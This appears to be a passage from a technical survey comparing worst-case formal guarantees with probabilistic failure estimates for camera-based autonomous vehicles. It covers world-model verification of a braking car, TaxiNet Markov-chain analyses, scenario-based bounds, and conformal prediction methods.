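*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, published in September 2026, gives the latents a physical meaning. It uses a world model, a network that learns to predict what a vehicle's sensors would observe. The state determines the geometry of the image, and the latents change only its appearance. If h is an intermediate picture of the scene, the model computes

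> (1 + γ(z)) ⊙ h + β(z),

where ⊙ denotes multiplication value by value. The factor γ and the offset β are simple linear functions of the latents z, so changing the light can brighten or darken the scene but can't move the obstacle. The model otherwise uses only operations that standard verifiers can bound.

The main test is a car that must brake before a stationary obstacle. The car is given its speed but has to estimate its distance from 32 × 32-pixel images. The world model for the colour version was trained on 150 simulated runs and has a single latent variable, the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. It has fewer than 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for an earlier GAN, and reproduced unseen images more accurately than the GAN did.

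The analysis divides the starting states, up to 60 metres and 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells and applies the following steps to each.

1. Simulate thousands of random starting states and latents. If any run hits the obstacle, mark the cell unsafe.
2. Otherwise, compute bounds on all the states that the car can reach, step by step, and split the cell where the bounds are too loose.
3. If that fails, analyse several steps together, so that the bounds keep track of how one step depends on another.
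4. If that also fails, work backwards from the collision and try to show that no state the car has reached by some intermediate step can lead to it.

The table compares the results with those of *Scalable Surrogate Verification*, which had left more than a third of the greyscale version undecided.

| Image model | Analysis | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
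| GAN, greyscale | earlier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale | new | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | new | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

All but three of the undecided cells in the last row are ones the program had not yet reached. Working backwards proved most of the safe cells for both image models. Step 3 decided only three cells in the greyscale version and none in the colour version.

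The number of unsafe cells is a poor measure of the perception network. The benchmark's strongest braking is 7.93 metres per second squared, so a car travelling at speed v needs at least v²/15.86 metres to stop. About 32% of the starting range lies within that distance, so even perfect perception couldn't prevent a collision there. Most of the cells where a collision was avoidable therefore turned out to be safe.

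These proofs cover every height of the sun, even if it changes arbitrarily from one image to the next. They don't cover rain, fog or a dirty lens, because the model has no latent variable for them. The training images all come from one simulated town, and the paper states that no formal guarantee connects the model to a real camera. It also doesn't claim that the bounds hold despite rounding errors in the software that computes them.

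One also cannot simply add a safety margin for the difference between the model and the camera. For the colour images, the typical error is about 12% of the full brightness range, or 30 of the 255 brightness levels. The competition's test for vision transformers, a common type of image network, allows each pixel to change by only one level, so a verifier would have to prove that the network tolerates changes at least 30 times as large. For the taxiing aircraft, the best world model reduces the error to about eight levels, but the paper only compares images for that system and does not prove anything about its safety.

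Local specifications could make these proofs easier. The braking analysis has to follow the car for up to 238 steps, and its bounds loosen over those steps. The weakest assumption already accounts for what happens over time, so a verifier would only need to consider one image at a time. With 10,000 cells this could mean 10,000 separate proofs, and the assumption would first need a sound model of the car's motion. But if developers retrained the network, they would only have to repeat the single-image proofs.

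### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Ladner and colleagues report on 13 tools that competed in July 2026. The table lists some of the networks in the competition, and its last column gives the number of input values that may vary. This number matters as much as the size of the network.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
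| Image classification with vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Taxiing, image generator and controller combined | 203,000 | 4 |
| Distance estimation, image generator and estimator combined | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| Image classification with VGG16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

A network's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that any tool can prove much about it. Some of the questions about VGG16, an older image classifier, cover changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers have just two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard operation to make verification easier. These transformers classify only about 60% of their test images correctly.

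Both benchmarks predate the 2025 competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, so they are not evidence that verifiers could handle more in 2026 than in 2025. The language for writing specifications did become more expressive, with a new version released in 2026. The taxiing benchmark requires a proof that the network's output stays close to a linear function of the aircraft's state. The old language couldn't express such a link between input and output, so the designers added a connection that copies the input to the output. The new version should also help with specifications that relate a true state to an estimate.

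The type of network can matter more than its size. For each of three perception networks in the braking study, the program had 10 GPU-hours to verify as many cells as it could.

| Perception network | Parameters | Average error | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.38 m | 120 |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 0.38 m | 55 |
| Large, with attention | 1.73 million | 0.17 m | 10 |

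Attention, the central operation in transformers, lets a network weigh each part of an image by its relation to the others. Verifiers still lack efficient bounds for attention. The most accurate of the three networks was also by far the hardest to verify, so a developer who needs a proof may have to accept a less accurate network.

A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The tool in second place, vibecheck, was developed over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. Certifying an aircraft would require stronger evidence of a tool's soundness than a good score.

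### If a foundation model does the perceiving

Foundation models are large networks that learn from very broad data and can serve many purposes, such as describing any street scene in words. A vision transformer with a billion parameters would be about 13,000 times as large as the networks in the competition. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) advise against trying to prove such a model correct as a whole. They propose that it produce an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and degrees of uncertainty, and that formal proofs focus on how the system then uses that description.

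For the taxiing aircraft, engineers could prove that the software assigns the estimate "2.8 metres, 12 degrees" to R→ and that the controller then turns left. This would not prove that the aircraft is really 2.8 metres from the line. Zheng and colleagues would support that claim with tests and statistical error bounds, and add a monitor that switches to a simple, verified controller when something goes wrong. Their programme therefore does not prove the second premise of the assume-guarantee rule.

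If a foundation model replaced TaxiNet and reported the same nine estimates, the weakest assumption and its six local specifications wouldn't change, because the algorithm never examines the network. A model that also reported other aircraft or closed taxiways would need a larger interface alphabet and a more detailed M1, but its number of parameters still wouldn't affect the assumption. If the model's estimates also depended on earlier images, a proof about single images wouldn't be enough, because the same image could produce different estimates. A verifier would have to consider whole sequences of images, or every state the model's memory could be in.

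Zheng and colleagues also recommend that a perception component report "unknown" when it can't interpret its input. The 2023 algorithm can treat this as a tenth estimate if engineers specify how the controller responds. If the controller brakes without steering, the assumption forbids "unknown" at R→ and L←, where braking as a fail-safe action also came too late.

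## When is a worst-case guarantee better than a probability of failure?

TaxiNet gives forbidden estimates too often for anyone to prove that it meets the assumption, and an airline can't learn from a failed proof how dangerous the aircraft is. In their 2023 companion study of the same aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues instead measured how often the network makes each mistake and calculated how likely the mistakes are to together cause an accident.

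### A Markov chain in place of the camera

The study replaces the camera and the network with a probabilistic abstraction, written α. For a true state s and an estimate s′,

> α(s, s′) = (test images taken in s that the network reads as s′) / (test images taken in s).

The counts come from a confusion matrix, a table that developers of classifiers routinely produce anyway. This is the one for heading, from the 11,108 test images:

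| True heading | Read as left | Read as ahead | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Ahead | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

A second matrix covers position, which this study divides into five intervals (3.2 metres each) instead of three. The network picked the correct interval in 62% of the images. It chose the wrong side of the centre line in 8 of the 5,997 images taken one interval from the centre, and it read 11% of the right-pointing images as left-pointing. Păsăreanu and colleagues' observation that it makes no blatant errors, such as confusing the two sides of the centre line, is therefore nearly true of position but not of heading.

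The abstraction, the controller and the dynamics together form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. At each step the chain draws an estimate, the controller picks a command, and the dynamics move the aircraft. PRISM then computes P=?[F(cte = −1)], the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway, and the probability that it eventually exceeds the heading limit. A calculation for 30 steps takes less than a tenth of a second, because the size of the abstraction depends on the number of possible estimates, not the size of the network.

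### A check that discards doubtful images

The study also measures the effect of the run-time check mentioned earlier, which uses the network's internal activations to flag doubtful images. A program used a separate set of 5,554 images to learn rules that link the values of certain neurons to errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One rule, which combines eight conditions on the neurons, applied to 755 of those images, and the network was wrong on all of them.

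On the 9,125 of the 11,108 test images that passed, the average position error fell from 1.19 to 1.07 metres and the average heading error from 7.9 to 6.4 degrees. The network chose the correct heading interval in 76% of these images, up from 70%, and the correct position interval in 66%, up from 62%. Heading accuracy rose most for aircraft pointing right, where it had been lowest, from 52% to 63%.

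In the model, the aircraft takes another picture whenever an image fails the check, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. Recalculating both chains from the published error rates gives the probability that the aircraft has broken either limit after a given number of movements:

| Movements | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 20 | 35% | 19% |
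| 30 | 48% | 28% |

The check roughly halves the danger at first and still removes about two fifths of it after 30 movements. The aircraft aborts if ten images in a row fail the check. Each image fails with probability 0.179, and the model treats failures as independent, so it gives ten failures in a row a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million. But the aircraft takes the ten images from the same place within moments of each other. If glare or a dirty lens caused the first failure, it will probably cause the next nine as well, and the aircraft will abort far more often than the model predicts.

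The coarse model of the aircraft also affects the probability of failure. With the same network and test images, the earlier calculation for the monitor, which used three position intervals, gave 49% after ten images, against 18% here. The main difference is that a sideways move now covers 3.2 metres instead of 5.3, so it takes more mistakes to bring the aircraft to the edge. Any fault in the model of the dynamics carries over to a figure such as 18%, just as it does to a list of forbidden estimates, even though the figure looks more precise.

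### How certain the probability is

The error rates are estimated from a finite number of images, only 629 of them for the interval farthest to the right. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore used the tool FACT to compute confidence intervals for the failure probability, at confidence levels from 95% to 99%. The calculation didn't get beyond three movements within two hours. The confidence intervals were narrower for the version with the check.

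Even that result required leaving out every mistake that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never read a left-pointing aircraft as right-pointing in 2,101 images, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%, at 95% confidence. In a shorter test, including such mistakes changed the interval very little but raised the computing time from 6 seconds to 141.

These intervals account only for random variation in which images were collected. If the images don't represent the conditions the system will face, collecting more from the same source won't reveal the problem.

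### What each guarantee leaves out

The study assumes that the test images are independent samples from the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, and that these conditions stay the same. If an airline tests in summer and operates in winter, the calculated probability no longer applies.

The chain also assumes that an error at one image doesn't make an error at the next more likely. Suppose a network misreads one image in ten, and two errors in a row cause an accident. If errors are independent, the probability that a given pair of consecutive images causes an accident is 1%. But if the errors all come from one trip in ten, on which the lens is dirty and the network misreads every image, the probability is 10%. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases, because it doesn't record which errors occurred together.

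In the five-interval model, two mistaken right turns from the centre line break the heading limit. The chain gives this a probability of about 1% in the first two movements, but an adversary who can place markings on the taxiway that the network misreads in a way that causes these turns can make it happen every time.

The worst-case guarantee covers all three situations because its assumption doesn't depend on what causes the errors. If the estimates satisfy the assumption, the modelled aircraft is safe in winter, with a dirty lens and under attack. If they don't, the guarantee gives no probability of failure, as Watson and colleagues object. The guarantee is lost whether a network violates the assumption once in a million images or on every other image.

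### Measuring errors separately in bright and dark conditions

Watson and colleagues deal with part of the problem of changing conditions. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones, and the network identified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. Among the dark images in which the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing ahead, the network classified 499 correctly and 621 as pointing left.

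They build a separate Markov chain for each condition. A "scenario" is a condition that lasts a fixed number of steps, here 20. For each scenario, PRISM computes a summary (A, b). The entry of b for a state s is the probability of failing during the scenario if it starts in s, and A gives the probabilities of ending in each of the safe states. Two scenarios in succession have the summary

> (A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂),

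because the system fails either in the first, or in the second after surviving the first. The summaries for the aircraft took about 80 seconds to compute, and one can then combine them in any order at almost no cost. Analysing a sequence of 64 bright scenarios as a single chain took PRISM 482 seconds.

The table shows the highest probability of failure over two scenarios, or 40 steps, if the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting on the line and pointing ahead.

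| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | All images pooled | 30.7% |

The last row treats the light as if it changed at random from one image to the next, as the 2023 study in effect did. Its result is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the right figure for a dark one. (The results aren't directly comparable with those of the 2023 chain, partly because the new matrices count errors in position and heading jointly.)

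### A bound for any order of conditions

Nobody knows in advance when a cloud will pass. Watson and colleagues therefore prove a bound that holds for every order of the scenarios. It uses statements of the form {φ} C {ψ} {ε}, where C is the summary of a scenario, φ and ψ are conditions on the probabilities of being in each state, and ε is a number. The statement means that if φ holds at the start, the system fails during C with a probability of at most ε, and if it survives, ψ holds at the end. The main rule is

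> If {φ} Cᵢ {φ} {ε} holds for every scenario C₁, …, Cₘ, then any sequence of k of them fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The proof follows a run from one scenario to the next. The system survives the first scenario with probability at least 1 − ε. Since φ then holds again, the same bound applies to the second, whichever scenario it is. The probability of surviving all k scenarios is therefore at least (1 − ε)ᵏ.

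The paper's small example has two safe states. In one scenario, the system fails with a probability of 0.2 from the first state and 0.1 from the second. The condition φ is that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The failure probability is highest when the first state has a probability of 0.7, when it is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. (The paper gives 0.15, which is slightly too low.) If the system survives, the two states have probabilities of about 0.58 and 0.42, so φ still holds. Two repetitions therefore fail with a probability of at most 1 − 0.83², or 31.1%. The exact figure, starting from probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, is about 30.1%, so the bound is only about one percentage point too high here.

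The hard part is finding a φ that every scenario preserves. The program picks a value of ε and defines φ as the set of all starting distributions from which every scenario fails with probability at most ε. It then uses a constraint solver to check whether every scenario preserves φ. If not, the program tries a larger ε.

In bright light alone, this works with ε = 0.01, so the probability of failure over ten consecutive scenarios, or 200 steps, is at most 9.6%. If bright and dark scenarios may alternate in any order, the paper reports a bound with ε = 0.306. The probability of failure is then at most 31% for one scenario, 52% for two and 97% for ten. The 97% bound is formally correct but useless in practice, in large part because the network performs poorly in the dark.

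A second case study, a simulated racing car that navigates by lidar, shows what the rule can do when perception is good. The conditions are track segments instead of lighting. On straight segments ε is 0, so the modelled car is safe on a straight track of any length. Allowing right turns raises ε to 0.13 per segment, and allowing left turns as well raises it to 0.74. A designer could conclude that the car might be acceptable on a clockwise circuit but not on an anticlockwise one. The paper recommends caution about the exact probabilities because the models are so abstract.

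The method combines the two kinds of guarantee by assuming the worst-case order of conditions and treating errors within each condition as random. An adversary can choose when darkness falls, but only at the boundary between two scenarios, and cannot choose the images. The guarantee covers dusk only if images taken then resemble those in one of the two datasets, and errors within a scenario must be independent from one step to the next.

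### From a required probability back to the network

Engineers often start with a failure probability that a regulator or customer will accept, and need to know how good the network must be to meet it. Pacti, the contract tool in the survey by Mitra and colleagues, can derive a perception contract for a required probability.

With the weakest assumption, we can do a simple version of the calculation by hand. The modelled aircraft can break a limit only after a forbidden estimate, so the probability of a failure is at most the probability of at least one forbidden estimate. That is at most the sum of the probabilities at the individual steps. If an aircraft may fail on at most 1% of trips, and a trip has 100 images, a forbidden estimate for at most 0.01% of the images the network processes in operation is sufficient.

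This calculation doesn't require errors to be independent, because the sum is an upper limit however the errors are grouped. It also counts only dangerous errors, whereas an accuracy requirement would penalise harmless ones too. The rate has to come from images the aircraft captures while this network is steering, since poor visibility may both cause errors and bring the aircraft into positions where they are dangerous. A tester would need about 30,000 independent images without a single forbidden estimate to establish a rate of 0.01% or less with 95% confidence, nearly three times as many as the TaxiNet dataset contains.

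### Error bounds with a stated confidence

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that uses N recorded errors to bound the next one. When the recorded errors are sorted from smallest to largest, the next error is no larger than the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ with a probability of at least 1 − α, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 recorded errors and α = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest. The technique works for any distribution of errors, provided that the new case is exchangeable with the recorded ones, which means that any order of the N + 1 cases would have been equally likely.

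The errors within one run of a vehicle aren't exchangeable, because each depends on what happened before. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by treating a whole run as a single case. It divides the states into regions and records the largest error in each region for each run. Conformal prediction then gives a bound ηᵢ for region i that holds throughout a new run with probability at least 1 − αᵢ. If the αᵢ sum to α, all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − α. Both guarantees hold however the errors within a run are correlated.

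The second half of the method is a worst-case analysis that computes every state the vehicle can reach if the error in each region may take any value up to ηᵢ at every step. If all those states are safe, the vehicle is safe in at least a fraction 1 − α of its runs. The map from states to permitted errors resembles a perception contract, but it comes with a confidence level for the whole run.

The test system was again a simulated underpowered car that must climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from images that the researchers had blurred. They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calculate the bounds and 2,000 for testing. The target confidence was 95%. They compared their method with an existing one whose bounds vary with time instead of with the state.

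| | Seven regions | Best time-based result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the widths of the reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 |
| Test runs within the error bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Verification time | 256 hours | 48 hours |

The state-based bounds gave reachable sets about 21% smaller than the time-based bounds did, because the network's errors depended strongly on where the car was. With only two regions, however, the widths summed to 9.845, much worse than the time-based result. Using more regions tightens the bounds, but the program must then follow more cases separately.

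The number of runs limits the confidence one can claim. If N + 1 is smaller than 1/α, the formula requires an error larger than any recorded, so the bound is infinite. To guarantee safety in all but one run in a million, Geng and colleagues would need at least 999,999 recorded runs, and more if they had to divide the permitted risk among several regions.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (June 2025) applies conformal prediction to single images to build the sets of possible states that its shield acts on. The test used a simulated wheeled robot on a taxiway and 5,500 images, 15% of them for calibration. Each set was meant to contain the true state with probability 95%, 99% or 99.5%. The shield permitted a command only if the best possible continuation was safe over the next five steps with probability at least 70%, 80% or 90%.

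Higher confidence made failures rarer but the sets larger. When a set is large, there may be no command that is safe in every state it contains, and the robot gets stuck. At 95% this rarely happened, and the robot completed more runs than with an ordinary shield that treated every estimate as correct. At the two higher levels, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with the ordinary shield.

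The formal guarantee is weaker than the experiment suggests. Conformal prediction would require calibration images from the states the shielded robot visits, but the shield changes which states it visits. The paper proposes to collect new images with the shield in place and recalibrate repeatedly, and leaves the proof to future work. It does prove that if a robot has perfect perception and never gets stuck, and each permitted command has a risk of at most λ, the probability of failing within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With the strictest setting, λ = 0.1, this bound is 96% for 30 steps, so even the proven part gives little assurance over long runs.

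### Testing whether the data still apply

None of these probabilities hold once the vehicle moves to a place unlike the one where the data was collected. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-step method for measuring how likely that is.

1. Collect runs in the original environment and compute a range for each error rate instead of a single value. The ranges define an interval Markov decision process, which stands for every system whose error rates lie within them. The real system is among these with a confidence of 1 − α.
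2. Compute the lowest probability of safe operation for any system in the collection. Call it 1 − β.
3. Collect runs in the new environment, and use Bayes' rule to update a prior belief about the error rates there. Then compute the probability 1 − γ that the rates lie within the original ranges.

The result is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in at least a fraction 1 − β of its runs in the new environment.

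Suppose the model allows a network to misread between 5% and 15% of images, and engineers have no prior opinion about the rate at a new airport. If the network misreads 10 of 100 images there, the probability that the true rate lies in that range is about 90%. If it misreads 25, the probability is below 1%, and the old safety figure should no longer be used. The probability would also be low if the network misread none, even though the new airport would then be safer than the old one, because the method only tests whether the model still fits.

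Peper and colleagues tried the method on an artificial task in which a vehicle follows waypoints and on the same kind of hill-climbing car. They report that it reliably distinguished environments like the original from altered ones. The method needs runs in which the true states are known, so engineers have to apply it before deployment and can't rely on it to detect a sudden fog bank. They say assume-guarantee methods share the gap it addresses, since a proof under an assumption is worth little if nobody checks the assumption where the system is used. For the weakest assumption, that check concerns the estimates themselves rather than how often they occur.

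### Which guarantee suits which system

The case for a worst-case guarantee is strongest when something on board can enforce the assumption about the network's outputs. An aircraft with an independent, trustworthy measurement of its position, like the one in the Collins Aerospace demonstration, could check every estimate from the network against the local specifications and reject any that violate them. If the model of the aircraft's motion were sound and its fail-safe action worked in time, the guarantee would hold in weather that no dataset contains, when someone has tampered with the markings, and after every retraining of the network. Engineers would need the network's error rates only to predict how often the aircraft would stop.

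A worst-case guarantee is also better when the acceptable failure rate is too low to measure. A developer who has to show fewer than one failure in a million runs will rarely have a million representative runs, and every software update may make the earlier runs obsolete. A probability calculated from fewer runs depends on independence assumptions that nobody has tested at such low failure rates.

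A probability of failure is more useful when conditions are stable, data are plentiful and an occasional failure is tolerable. For example, a warehouse robot might drive the same aisles under constant artificial light, have thousands of recorded runs and at worst scrape a shelf. Its network will sometimes violate the weakest assumption, so the worst-case analysis can only confirm that a collision is possible. With a probability, the operator can compare two networks, decide whether a run-time check is worth the extra stops it causes, and judge whether the scrapes cost less than a better camera.

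Vehicles on public roads and taxiways mostly fall between these cases, because their designers can collect a great deal of data but can't control the weather. It makes sense to use statistics for whatever the data represent well and the worst case for the rest, as Watson and colleagues do with the order of lighting conditions and Geng and colleagues do with errors inside their bounds. Engineers should base this division on what they can defend with evidence. For example, ordinary sensor noise may well be random, unlike the time at which the sun drops into the camera's view.

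For TaxiNet as published, the failure probability is more informative than the worst-case guarantee. The guarantee's assumption identifies which estimates endanger the aircraft, but the network is known to produce them. A 48% probability of failure within 30 movements, even from a crude model, is reason enough not to let the network steer alone.
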